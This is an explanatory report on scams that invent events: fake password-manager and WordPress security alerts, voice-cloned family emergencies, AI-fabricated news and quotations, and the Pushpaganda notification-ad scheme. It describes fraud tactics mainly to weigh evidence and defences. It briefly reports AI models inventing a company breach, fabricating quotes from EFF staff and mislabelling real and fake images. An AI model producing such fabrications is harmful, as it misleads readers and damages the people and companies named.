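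The criminals had sent their links through a commercial mailing service that doesn't forward people to known phishing sites, so by 3 October anyone who clicked the button got an error message.

This did not stop whoever was behind the fake pages. Datadog Security Labs' *Hook, line, and vault* (2026) traced 13 lookalike domains registered between September 2025 and February 2026, and four successive versions of the fake login page. Datadog's researchers couldn't tell whether one group ran them all or several groups shared the software. The first version collected passwords and account keys. Later ones also asked for one-time login codes, and the last could appear in ten languages. Some versions used a commercial service, priced from $145 to more than $1,495 a month, that hides pages from security scanners. The story barely changed, and in February 2026 the criminals were still sending false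 Watchtower alerts.

### A death certificate for a living customer

In mid-October 2025 another set of emails told LastPass customers that a relative had uploaded a death certificate to open their vault. According to LastPass (2025), the criminals made up a support case with a priority level and an identification number for the agent in charge. A link to cancel the request led to a page that asked for the master password. The criminals also phoned some recipients, posing as LastPass staff, and urged them to use the page.

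The recipient of this email knows the death certificate is wrong because she is alive. In most frauds, recognizing a false claim would stop the victim from going along, but here it gives her a reason to act. The criminals claim only that someone else has made a mistake or is trying to rob her, so the more certain she is that the certificate is wrong, the more she wants to cancel the request.

The criminals had forged the sender's address to match a genuine LastPass one, and they also told recipients to confirm that the email came from it. They closed with a reminder never to share the master password.

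Google's threat researchers linked the fake site to CryptoChameleon, a group that steals cryptocurrency, and the same servers hosted imitations of Coinbase, Binance and Gmail. LastPass got the first phishing site taken down. In its account, LastPass does not link this group to the fake desktop application from the same month.

### Why customers might believe it

LastPass really had lost customers' data three years earlier. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined the company £1.2 million and describes the breach in its *Penalty Notice* (2025). In August 2022 LastPass announced that an intruder had taken some of its source code. On 15 September its chief executive said there was no evidence that the incident had involved customer data or vaults. On 22 December he announced that a thief had copied customers' account details and a backup of their encrypted vaults.

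LastPass's reassuring statement in September 2022 was about the first intrusion, which had not reached customer data. But the thief had used material from that intrusion to get into the backup, and was copying it between 19 August and 22 September, before and after the statement, without LastPass knowing. The October 2025 denial was correct, but customers who remembered 2022 had some reason to wait for the next update before believing it.

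The earlier theft also meant that an internet search wouldn't expose the invented one. Anyone who looked up a LastPass breach in October 2025 would have found plenty of genuine reports, some fairly recent. The cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT found that hackers had stolen $12.38 million from LastPass users on two days in December 2024, and ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* presents this as a consequence of the 2022 theft. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of the vaults in unencrypted form, but a worried customer skimming the headlines would probably have missed that.

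The 2022 theft might have supplied the mailing list too. The stolen data included the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK, and LastPass warned at the time that the thief might use it for phishing. LastPass had about 1.9 million UK users, roughly one resident in 36, so nearly all emails sent to random British addresses would reach people who didn't use it. However, LastPass has not reported that the 2025 emails went to addresses on the stolen list, and Bitwarden's customers received the same kind of message, so the criminals evidently had another way of finding customers or accepted that most emails would go to other people.

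The death certificate story resembles a real feature called emergency access. As LastPass describes it, a customer can name trusted contacts who may ask to open her vault if she dies or can't manage it herself. She chooses a waiting period and can decline the request before it ends. If she does nothing, the vault opens. The real system therefore already has a deadline, and ignoring a genuine request could do serious harm.

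A careful customer could spot differences between the fake request and a real one. A real request is made from inside LastPass by a contact who has a LastPass account and has accepted an invitation, so nobody could have made one against a customer who had never named a contact. But she would have to remember that she hadn't named one, or check, and anyone who checked by opening the vault directly would already have avoided the fraud.

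This suggests why the stories were plausible, but it doesn't show how many people believed them. Account alarms did badly in the San Diego hospital trial, and password manager users may be even warier because they hear warnings like Kosak's several times a year. But they also have more to lose from a vault breach than a hospital employee has from one stolen password.

### The same fraud before good AI writing tools

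In 2020, criminals planted reports of data breaches in Google's search results. They created web pages, or took over existing ones, and filled them with a well-known company's name and the words "data breach". Google Alerts, which emails people when new search results match a keyword, then sent subscribers links to the pages. Those who clicked were led to fake giveaways, unwanted browser extensions or malicious software, according to TechRadar's *Google Alerts accidentally circulating malware among users*. All the companies it names, including Dropbox, PayPal and Target, had already suffered real breaches.

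Google sent the notices to people who had set up alerts for subjects such as breaches at PayPal and were therefore already concerned, so the criminals did not have to find worried customers or write to them. The text also took little work to produce. Tom's Guide's *Beware of Google Alerts data-breach notifications* reports that investigators found about 2,000 files of keyword-filled text on one hacked website, copied from public sources on subjects as remote as dog breeding and vaping. The oldest dated from July 2018. Search engines picked up the pages because they contained the right words, and it hardly mattered whether they made sense.

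The fake alerts to WordPress site owners in December 2023 were closer to the LastPass fraud. Criminals posing as the security team of WordPress, which is software for running websites, wrote to administrators about a serious flaw in their sites. WordPress warned in its *Alert* (2023) that the criminals wanted administrators to install a malicious plugin, or add-on program. According to Wordfence's *PSA*, the supposed patch created a hidden administrator account and gave the criminals full control of the site.

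The criminals gave the flaw a number in the format used by CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Wordfence, which makes security software for WordPress, found that the number was not valid at the time. An administrator could have discovered this in a minute by looking it up, so inventing the number was riskier for the criminals than inventing a stolen password. But the number also made the warning look official, and people who recognise the format may not bother to check.

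The fake download site also imitated a real WordPress convention. WordPress runs its plugin directory in many languages, with a language code and a dot in front of the main address. The criminals used a hyphen instead of the dot, which made the address a separate domain that WordPress did not own. Few people would notice the difference. Within days, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued its own warning, *Ongoing Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Targeting WordPress* (2023).

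Someone repeated the fraud in April 2025 against owners of online shops that use WooCommerce, a WordPress add-on. Wolcott (2025), in *Fake Security Vulnerability Phishing Campaign Targets WooCommerce Users*, judged from the similar emails and malicious code that the same criminals or close imitators were responsible. This time the senders named the recipient's own shop as affected. Any bulk mailing program can fill in a shop's address, so this tailoring doesn't need a language model.

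Recipients who commented on WooCommerce's *Dev Advisory* reported more than a dozen other sender domains. One had clicked, thinking the email was genuine. Another asked whether a real WooCommerce address was fake, and a staff member explained that the domain was authentic but that he could find no support request from her. The false alerts had made the company's real email look suspect, much as Equifax's odd web address had made its real site look suspect.

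### Victims and later campaigns

The number of people who fell for the password manager frauds is unknown. LastPass published no count of customers who installed the fake application or entered their master password, and neither Malwarebytes nor Datadog gives one for 1Password. Wordfence found no infections among its own users in 2023, but WordPress site owners who install security software are probably not typical.

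Criminals have repeatedly targeted LastPass customers, which suggests that the frauds are profitable, or at least inexpensive to run. CyberInsider's *LastPass warns users of active campaign targeting master passwords* lists the false stories used in 2026. In January, the criminals told customers to back up their vaults before a maintenance window. In March, they claimed there was suspicious activity on customers' accounts, in messages made to look like part of an internal email exchange. In July, they asked customers to review updated security policies and sent them to a page offering a software download. LastPass (2026) stated that its systems were unaffected and that it had not yet established what the download did.

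The July story contains no emergency. It resembles the notices about vacation and dress code rules that got the most clicks in San Diego. If the criminals also found that routine notices get more clicks, invented breaches may be a less effective pretext than the publicity suggests. But there are no click rates for any of these campaigns, and different groups may have been behind them.

### Did AI write the messages?

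LastPass, Malwarebytes, ThaiCERT and Datadog all described the 2025 campaigns, but none of their accounts shows that AI wrote the messages. That doesn't prove people wrote them, because a short, correct security alert looks the same whoever wrote it. *As AI supercharges phishing scams, 1Password introduces built-in protection* (Atwell, 2026) blames AI for making phishing more common and harder to spot, but this is a general claim in a company's announcement of its own product, not evidence about these emails.

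The 2023 emails don't look like the work of a good language model. Sucuri's *Analysis of the Fake WordPress CVE-2023-46182 Patch Plugin & Phishing Campaign* reproduces one that gets the name of the supposed flaw wrong, with "remove" in place of "remote". The 2020 fraud used copied text. Criminals were inventing breaches and security flaws, and building convincing websites to go with them, without any apparent help from AI, so this kind of fraud doesn't need it.

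AI may still make such frauds cheaper, but it can save little on the writing. The criminals could send every LastPass customer the same email, because the invented hack supposedly affected all of them. If someone spent eight hours writing it at $2.25 an hour, the worldwide average wage that Heiding's group assumed, the text would cost $18, or about a fiftieth of a cent for each of 100,000 recipients. One month of the service that hid some of the fake 1Password pages cost at least eight times that $18.

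AI would be more likely to save the scammers time on the phone calls in the death certificate fraud, because each call needed a caller who could answer whatever the customer asked. LastPass gave no indication that AI made the calls.

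## Fake family emergencies: cloned voices and doctored photographs

LastPass could deny the invented break-in on the day it found the emails, but no company or newsroom can deny a car crash, arrest or kidnapping that a fraudster invents to deceive one family. The relative in the story could easily deny it, so the fraudster needs the money before anyone speaks to her.

### A voice and a story

Fake family emergencies are older than generative AI, and the simplest version involves no imitation. *Using Codebooks to Detect Cybercrime Topics in Text Narratives* (2026), which sets out rules for sorting fraud complaints, has a category for fake relatives in peril. In one complaint it quotes, a stranger phoned to say that the complainant's daughter was in jail and needed money for her release. The complainant sent $760 and then $320 through a payment app, realised it was a scam, and asked unsuccessfully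 for a refund.

In another version, the caller poses as the relative, often a grandchild. This can work because crying changes a voice, a phone line makes it less distinct, and a worried grandmother may say the grandchild's name before the caller does. Such a caller needs no research and can dial numbers at random.

AI can fake evidence of a family emergency by cloning a relative's voice. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), software can copy a voice from a few seconds of publicly available audio. The fraudster must still find a recording of the relative and the phone number of someone who would pay to help them, so cloning is better suited to targeted calls than to random dialling.

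The committee describes the case of Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida who heard what seemed to be her daughter, crying and saying that she had been in a car accident and was in legal trouble. Brightwell handed more than $15,000 in cash, supposedly for bail, to a courier who came to her home. She discovered the fraud only when she spoke to her real daughter. The committee attributes the voice to AI but doesn't explain how anyone established this, and the older fraud shows that a human impostor can sometimes be convincing too.

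### Photographs as proof of life

Proof of life is evidence that a hostage is alive and in the kidnapper's hands. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (5 December 2025) warns of criminals who fake this evidence. They text someone to claim that they have kidnapped a relative, often threaten violence unless the family pays at once, and send a photo or video that they took from social media or another public site and altered.

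The pictures often contain mistakes, such as a missing tattoo or scar or a body with the wrong proportions. Parents are better able than most people to notice these, and might even recognise the original photo. Some criminals therefore send the picture in a message that soon disappears, and the FBI advises people to take a screenshot.

The FBI also warns families who post about a missing person that scammers may contact them. These families, like those of the missing in Nepal, can't phone the person to check.

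The warning gives no count of victims or losses and does not mention AI, though IC3 lists it as further reading in the AI chapter of its annual report. Criminals could alter photographs by hand long before image generators existed, so the warning is good evidence of the tactic but weaker evidence that criminals use AI to carry it out.

### Can people hear a clone?

In most experiments on cloned voices, listeners judge whether a recording is real or AI-generated. In the newest large one, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements through an online game. In each round, a player heard one clip, chose "real" or "fake", and then learned the answer. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in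 *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers and removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings. Their first experiment used clones and real voices, and another added less convincing AI voices.

| Study | Listeners | AI voices recognised as AI | Real voices recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 138 speech systems | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
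| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the test without other AI voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the test with other AI voices | 50 | 30% | 72% |

Guessing would get 50% in each column. In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, listeners called the clones human almost as often as the real voices.

The 71.2% includes many older systems. For commercial services, which a fraudster could easily use, the figure was 61.3%. At these rates, someone who hung up whenever a voice sounded fake would miss about four in ten commercial clones and hang up on more than a third of genuine callers. Players had also become more suspicious of real recordings, recognising 72.7% of them in a 2021 version of the game but 64.1% in 2026, while their success with fakes had barely changed.

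Müller and Choong's detection software was 94.5% accurate, but only 83.7% accurate on fakes from systems built like language models. People answering the phone don't normally have such software. Content marking, a hidden signal that identifies AI-made material, also wouldn't help them unless their phones could check for it.

A frightened parent is more likely to wonder whether the caller is her daughter than whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to a further 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking, without telling them that some voices were AI-generated. The median listener said "same" every time when both clips were real and from one speaker, 83.3% of the time when one was a clone, and 11.1% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

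By that measure, a cloned voice is far better than an impostor who happens to sound similar. The advantage is probably smaller in a real fraud, because a panicking victim doesn't compare two clean recordings and may blame any difference on crying or a bad phone line.

### Scam scripts and familiar voices

Listeners in these experiments could concentrate better than someone taking a real call, because they expected nothing bad to happen. But they didn't know the speakers, and a mother might notice something wrong in her child's voice that a stranger would miss.

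In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had human speakers and AI voices read the same scam scripts, in calm and urgent versions. Their 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. The study is too small to give a reliable detection rate for fake family emergencies, and it used generic AI voices, just two human speakers, and scripts about banks, taxes and prizes. It suggests, however, that hesitations and emotion are poor signs of a human caller, since participants relied on them and were often wrong.

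*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies. Five found accuracy between 60% and 80%, while others found it close to chance or well below. In one study, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. Knowing the voice evidently didn't protect them, although people usually know a daughter's voice better than a professor's. Gohsen and colleagues also gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting fakes, but it is much milder than the stress of hearing a child cry.

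The closest test of the fraud itself is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from the trusted number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work particularly well for a family emergency. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often the scam would succeed. No comparison group heard a stranger's voice or saw an unknown number, so the study can't separate the clone's effect from the familiar number's.

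Tu, Doupé and colleagues, in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them and found that forging the caller ID alone significantly increased compliance.

Training people to listen more carefully looks like a weak defence. In Müller and Choong's game, players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% of the time after more than 15, but people who kept playing may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices without improving their judgements.

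### What the complaint figures can show

IC3 classifies fake family emergencies under confidence and romance fraud. In 2025, that category had 23,159 complaints, of which 626 mentioned AI, with losses of about $19 million. These include over $5 million lost to "distress" scams, which IC3 describes as using cloned voices. It doesn't say how many complaints account for the $5 million or how many victims actually heard a cloned voice.

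The FBI received 357 complaints about "emergency scams" the year before, with losses of $2.7 million, or about $7,600 per complaint, according to Briefly's *Crims using social media images in virtual kidnapping scams*. If the two categories match, losses nearly doubled in a year, but this could reflect more fraud, larger payments or more reporting. IC3 has no separate figure for kidnapping hoaxes, which may be counted under extortion instead, where 1,764 complaints mentioned AI.

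The "AI related" label means only that the complaint mentions AI. IC3 thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved, and victims of fake family emergencies could miss it too. Others may mistake a human voice for a clone. Müller and Choong's players called 35.9% of genuine recordings fake, and someone who has just learned that the caller wasn't her granddaughter has even more reason to suspect a clone.

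The Federal Trade Commission's reports also don't separate AI fraud from other fraud, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. AARP describes an Ohio woman who lost $5,000 because she thought her granddaughter was in jail. A US senator said the voice she heard sounded just like her granddaughter's, but AARP says only that it was "possibly" a copy. AARP's helpline also supplied some of the 531,000 fraud reports that Microsoft researchers analysed. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold from 2023 to 2025, AARP reports. Some of that rise is probably real, but some must come from victims having heard more about AI.

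Even if these scams are greatly underreported, their losses would still be small compared with total reported fraud losses. The Federal Trade Commission estimates that older Americans may have lost as much as $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, about 34 times what they reported. Multiplying the $5 million by 34 gives $170 million, or about 2% of the investment losses reported to IC3 in 2025. Money is a poor measure of the harm, though, because a mother who believes for an hour that someone has kidnapped her child suffers even if she pays nothing.

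### When the relative doesn't answer

People don't expect one family's accident to be in the news, so the fraudster doesn't need to plant a fake report. Only the relative, or someone with her, can reliably say whether the accident happened.

Threats, a deadline and a disappearing photo leave the family less time to reach the supposed victim. The story also explains why they might not pick up, since a prisoner or a hostage can't answer the phone. An unanswered call can therefore seem to confirm the emergency, though it is only weak evidence of one.

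Suppose that ten in every 1,000 such demands for money are genuine, and that a daughter misses half of her mother's calls when she is safe and all of them in a real emergency. She would miss the call in all ten genuine cases and in 495 of the 990 false ones, so one unanswered call raises the chance that the emergency is real from 1% to only about 2%. These numbers are invented, but an unanswered call is weak evidence of an emergency whenever false alarms are common and people often miss calls.

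### Calling back and family passwords

The best check is to end the call and phone the relative on a number already in the address book. This works however good the clone is, and even if the caller ID is forged, because forging it doesn't change where the victim's own call goes. A criminal could intercept that call by persuading the phone company to move the relative's number to another phone, but IC3 received only 971 complaints of this in 2025, across all kinds of fraud. If the relative doesn't answer, the next step is to call someone likely to be with the relative, or the jail or hospital in the story, using a number from an independent source.

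It is hard to get a frightened person to hang up. According to Bhatti and colleagues' summary, Tu and colleagues found that people often went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Someone who believes a kidnapper is listening may think that hanging up will get her daughter hurt. A short delay on the payment would give her more time to call and check on her daughter.

The FBI and the Senate committee also recommend a password that only the family knows. The family can ask for it during the call, which might help when they can't reach the relative on her own phone. However, a caller who poses as a police officer or lawyer has an excuse for not knowing it, and the caller in the case of the daughter in jail never claimed to be her. A real relative may also forget a word she has never used, particularly after an accident. Failing to give the password is therefore a reason to call back,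 but it doesn't prove fraud.

The committee calls the password "highly effective" but cites no trial. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* suggested passwords because they saw no other immediate defence, and the researchers didn't test whether families would remember to ask for one. The case for calling back is stronger because it can reach the real relative, and the deception of Brightwell ended when she spoke to her daughter. But no experiment described here measured how many people would call back during an alarming call.

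Researchers could test both measures by randomly assigning families to agree on a password, practise calling back, or do neither, and then making simulated calls months later. If 40% of untrained families complied with the caller and a measure halved that share, about 80 families per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A false report of a crash could cause serious distress, so researchers would probably have to use a milder story, such as a lost wallet. The results might then overstate how well people remember the advice when terrified.

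## False news made by AI: invented breach reports and the Pushpaganda campaign

A fraudster who invents a family emergency doesn't need news coverage, but one who invents a breach at a large company may, because customers can search for it and find nothing. A search about LastPass would turn up coverage of a real past breach, but most companies have no well-known breach. A false news report would give customers something to find. Such a report can come from an AI model's mistake that someone publishes as news, or the fraudster can have AI write one.

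### Three incidents without names

An opinion article published in CyberScoop in April 2026 describes three incidents. In the first, a language model invented a breach at a company, and its account was detailed and technical enough that a reporter at a reputable outlet asked the company for comment. Within hours, the company was drafting statements about the invented breach.

The second story was about a real breach that a company had dealt with years before. A news outlet redesigned its website, which gave its old articles new addresses and timestamps. Search engines treated the articles as new, AI-powered news aggregators flagged a developing story, and the company had to answer questions about the breach. The aggregators relied on the new timestamps, a mistake simpler software could also make, and AI did not invent any of the story.

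In the third incident, a cybersecurity publication reported that a payment fraud had cost a British company close to a billion pounds. AI had made up the report's quotations from a well-known researcher, who had never spoken to the publication. The article leaves open whether the fraud took place.

These accounts are hard to check because Sullivan and Callow, who wrote the article, withheld the details, saying that full disclosure could cause harm. CyberScoop's editors confirmed with them that the incidents had happened, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from the companies. Sullivan and Callow work on communications at FTI Consulting, which advises companies in crises, so companies in this position are potential clients.

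Public cases make the third incident plausible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that a WebProNews article about a breach of 100 million Swedish records quoted its cybersecurity director, Eva Galperin, who had never spoken to the site. The editor of another site, WinBuzzer, admitted that the bogus EFF quotations in his articles came from AI tools. *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) names five nonexistent EFF experts whom a single site quoted within two months. Established newsrooms have also published AI-made quotations. The technology site Ars Technica took down a story containing them two days after publishing it in February 2026 and later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

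In these cases, AI invented quotes from people, which is much less than inventing a whole breach. But readers might use an expert's name to help judge whether a breach report is genuine.

### How one claim becomes several

A false report would be more useful to a fraudster once other outlets had repeated it. Sullivan and Callow describe how that could happen. A reporter or an automated site publishes the story, and aggregators pass it on to people who follow the company. Threat intelligence feeds, streams of attack data that security teams subscribe to, may then pick it up. Software that rates how risky suppliers are may lower the company's score, and a customer may cut its connection to the company as a precaution. If outsiders notice, the cut connection looks like evidence of a breach.

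Their incidents illustrate only the early steps. In the first, a reporter called, and in the second, aggregators flagged the story. Their account includes no example of a threat feed or supplier rating that changed because of either story.

There is better evidence that false claims from criminal markets waste security teams' time. Group-IB, which identified the brokers advertising invented breaches, checked some of their sample data. In one advertisement, someone had apparently used translation software on the column headings, and "IP address" had become the Arabic for "intellectual property". In another, for a Gulf bank's card records, the names and phone numbers in the first two records came from a 2021 Facebook leak, and the scrambled passwords from a 2020 leak at another company, Eatigo. The phone numbers belonged to real people, so checking a few could have seemed to confirm the breach.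 Group-IB advises companies to compare whole records with their own data.

Two hoaxes in Maine show how several reports can rest on one claim. The state's attorney general requires companies to report data breaches and used to publish the reports in an online database. On 8 June 2026 someone filed a notice in the name of Discord, a messaging platform, claiming that a breach had affected 10 million people. Hackread's *Maine Govt Portal Lists 10M Discord Data Breach Notice* pointed out odd details in the filing, but on 11 June the site carried a second false notice, this time in the name of VRChat, a virtual reality platform, according to CPO Magazine's *VRChat Data Breach Notice Posted to Maine Government Website*. Several national news outlets covered the VRChat story, though its only source was an unknown person's filing.

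UploadVR, a virtual reality news site, exposed the VRChat notice as fake by emailing the employee named in it. The email bounced at once because the address didn't exist. Infosecurity Magazine had found the letter convincing and could see no clear motive beyond mischief. The Office of the Maine Attorney General removed both notices and took its whole breach database offline while it reviewed its procedures. The database held nearly 6,000 entries, according to SecurityWeek's *Maine Disables Data Breach Portal Due to Fake Submissions*, and people temporarily couldn't use it to check real breaches. The office had already posted a false breach story in February 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake data breaches*.

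None of these accounts of the 2026 hoaxes mentions AI. A language model could easily write such a letter, as could anyone who had read a few real ones.

Exaggerating a real incident can work as well as inventing one. In June 2025 Google reported that hackers had been phoning people to trick them into giving access to one of its internal databases, according to TechRepublic. By late August, several outlets were reporting that Google had warned all Gmail users about a major security problem. In *Google Data Breach Exposes 2.5 Billion Gmail Users to New Scam Risks* (2025), the security company Trend Micro said more than 2.5 billion users could be at risk. In *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), published on 1 September, Google denied having issued the warning, and Trend Micro corrected its page two days later. Anyone who received a fake Gmail alert in the week before the correction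 and searched for the story could have found a page from a security company that seemed to confirm it.

### A picture of a broken bridge

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook parts of northwest England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. They found no damage, but 32 passenger and freight services were delayed, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

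The evidence that the picture was AI-generated is limited. The transport minister, Lord Hendy, called it AI-generated in a parliamentary answer, but news reports said only that this was suspected. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which picked out places that might have been manipulated. Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) still described the picture's origin as unverified and the use of AI as only suspected. Chatbots are also unreliable at telling whether images are real. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* reports that the AI system Grok labelled a fake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as real and a genuine police video as fake.

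People had just felt a real earthquake, so the picture of a broken bridge needed no explanation, and whoever made it had to invent only the damage.

Network Rail was probably right to stop the trains. According to Lord Hendy's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), staff treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from the public. They stopped trains while they checked drivers' reports, cameras and sensors and visited the site. Delaying 32 trains does far less harm than running one onto a broken bridge. Network Rail could also inspect the bridge itself and settle the matter within two hours. A bank's customers can't inspect its computers, so they have to rely on others to tell them whether a breach happened.

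False reports of public accidents may not last long where police or reporters are nearby. In July 2025, Chinese authorities quickly identified and punished people who had used AI to fabricate news of a cruise boat accident, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Causes Public Panic and Police Action in China*.

### Pushpaganda: false news that leads to false alarms

Nobody tried to make money from the Lancaster picture, as far as anyone knows. A campaign that the security company HUMAN described in April 2026 used AI-made news for profit from the start. Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, named it Pushpaganda, after the push notifications it relied on. It worked in five steps:

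1. The operators filled 113 web domains with sensational AI-made articles and pictures. Common subjects were government payments and implausibly cheap smartphones.
2. The articles appeared in Google Discover, a personalised list of stories on Android home screens and in blank tabs of the Chrome browser. The researchers couldn't tell whether the operators had paid for the placement or manipulated Google's ranking.
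3. Anyone who opened an article saw a request for permission to send notifications. People often agreed just to get the request out of the way or to reach the article.
4. The site then sent alarming notifications directly to the person's device. They included false arrest warrants, bank deposits and tax reviews, and missed calls that seemed to come from the recipient's mother.
5. Anyone who tapped a notification landed on another of the operators' sites, which showed adverts and often asked for permission again.

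The false news and the false incidents served different purposes. The articles drew people to the site and got their permission to contact them later. They did nothing to make the false arrest warrant that followed more believable, as it was unrelated to the site that sent it. The icons on the notifications didn't match those sites either. The operators used AI to help produce the articles and pictures, and the fake endorsements by celebrities and doctors in some of the adverts. They would hardly have needed it to write the notifications, which were only a few words long.

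A criminal who wants a password needs the recipient to keep believing the story after the click, but the Pushpaganda operators earned money from adverts that loaded as soon as someone clicked. Someone who tapped on a false warrant, saw at once that it was nonsense and closed the page had still earned them something, so they could use stories that would never persuade anyone to pay a fine.

This makes click rates a fairly good guide here, though they are a poor guide to most fraud. In the San Diego hospital trial, 18.6% of staff clicked on an invented speeding ticket, and a false warrant raises a similar worry. But the trial used emails, and people who receive dozens of false phone notifications probably start to ignore them. The operators would benefit from a click whatever the reason for it, and Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN told The Hacker News that many people click on notifications quickly, either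 to get rid of them or to find out more.

The method is older. The Hacker News notes that in September 2025 the security company Infoblox described another group that abused notifications in the same general way.

### What 240 million bid requests measure

At its peak, the campaign was associated with about 240 million bid requests in seven days. When a page with advertising space loads, software sends out a bid request to invite advertisers to buy that space. The figure therefore measures how much advertising space the operators offered for sale on their pages, not how many people visited them.

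One person can generate many advertising requests, because they may open many pages, each page can have several advertising spaces, and software may offer the same space through more than one marketplace. The operators increased the count further with code that made background tabs switch between their pages, loading new adverts each time. Someone who left a tab open unattended could have generated hundreds of requests.

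If each page load produced ten requests, the 240 million requests would represent 24 million page loads. That would mean 2.4 million visitors if each loaded ten pages that week, but only 24,000 if the rotating tabs pushed the average to 1,000 pages. These averages are hypothetical, but HUMAN's figures don't rule out either one.

HUMAN's figures for another scheme, Low5, allow a rough comparison with Pushpaganda. Low5 peaked at about 2 billion bid requests a day on up to 40 million devices, or at least 50 requests per device. Pushpaganda peaked at about 34 million requests a day, less than 2% of Low5's peak. At 50 requests per device, it would have involved about 690,000 devices a day. But Low5 used apps with code that made the device visit pages and click on adverts, so its ratio may not apply to Pushpaganda.

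The bid requests also leave out some of the people harmed, such as anyone who worried about a false warrant on their phone but never tapped it. The financial losses in the count fall mainly on advertisers, who paid for adverts that people had not chosen to see. HUMAN also warns of financial scams but gives no figure for money that visitors lost. The company sells protection against advertising fraud, which helps explain why it could count adverts but not victims.

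### Google's response

HUMAN gave Google the full list of domains, and Google confirmed that it had introduced a fix to keep such content out of Discover. Google told The Hacker News that it had launched the fix before learning of the report, which is consistent with HUMAN's account. By then, the campaign had spread from India to the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and Britain. Google also pointed to its rules against using AI mainly to manipulate search rankings.

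A fix to the feed stops new people from arriving, but it doesn't withdraw permissions that people have already given. They could keep receiving false warrants until they block each site in their browser or the sites stop sending them.

Google has since described more general filters. In *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, Southern (2026) reported on 4 December that company slides show Discover using the signals that Google Search applies to low-quality AI content. An eligibility check also filters out content that breaks Google's policies. It is unknown how many Pushpaganda articles these measures would have caught.

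Facebook pages are another way to earn the same kind of advertising income. AAP FactCheck's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* describes pages that posed as Australian news outlets and sent readers to a site full of adverts. One page used an AI-made image to falsely report that Senator Pauline Hanson had collapsed in parliament. Enough worried people contacted her that she issued a statement.

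### Fake news pages for investment fraud

On 27 October 2025, hours after the Maltese government presented its budget, scam articles in the style of the *Times of Malta* spread on social media. They contained invented interviews in which ministers recommended an AI-powered investment platform (Times of Malta, *Deepfake scam articles impersonate ministers after Budget Day*, 2025). According to FastBull's *Deepfake Scam Hits Malta* (2025), the platform promised €850 a week from a single payment of €215, and some articles included a deepfake video of the economy minister. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1290* lists several other Maltese news outlets, the financial regulator and a bank among those harmed.

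The budget was real, and people expected ministers to talk about money that day. The fraudsters added only an interview, which was easy to invent because newspapers publish exclusive interviews, so a reader who found it nowhere else would have had little reason to be suspicious. The promised return of nearly four times the stake every week was much harder to believe, and the fraudsters used the ministers' names and faces to make it more credible.

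The database entry mentions reported losses but gives no total. Other Maltese cases suggest how large they can be. MaltaToday (2026) reports that four victims lost nearly €500,000 to a deepfake scam run by a cryptocurrency fraud network that Europol dismantled in December 2025. One victim of an earlier fraud, which allegedly used a deepfake of the prime minister, reportedly lost €53,250, according to AI Incident Database's *General public of Malta*. It is unclear in either case how much the fake video or a fake article contributed to the losses, since investment frauds often involve weeks of contact with a supposed adviser.

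An investment scam can start with a false story about another subject. AAP FactCheck's *Fake political spat used to peddle AI investment scam* describes one on a copy of the Australian broadcaster ABC's website. The page reported an invented television clash between two politicians, with an AI-made picture of one of them storming out. It then sent readers to a site that asked for their personal and financial details. The quarrel attracted readers, and ABC's branding made the page look trustworthy. Pal (2026), in *Scammers are now cloning trusted news websites to steal your money*, describes the same combination of copied news sites, AI-made content and fake investments.

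Fraudsters can copy the look of a news site without AI, just as Sweeting copied Equifax's site in 20 minutes. AI makes it easier to fill the copy with interviews, pictures and video that fit the day's news. The Maltese fraudsters had their copy online within hours of the budget.

### Search results and AI assistants as confirmation

A copied newspaper page fools only readers who don't check the story elsewhere. A reader who went to the real *Times of Malta* site wouldn't have found the interview. To deceive readers who check, a fraudster has to get the false claim into the places where they would look.

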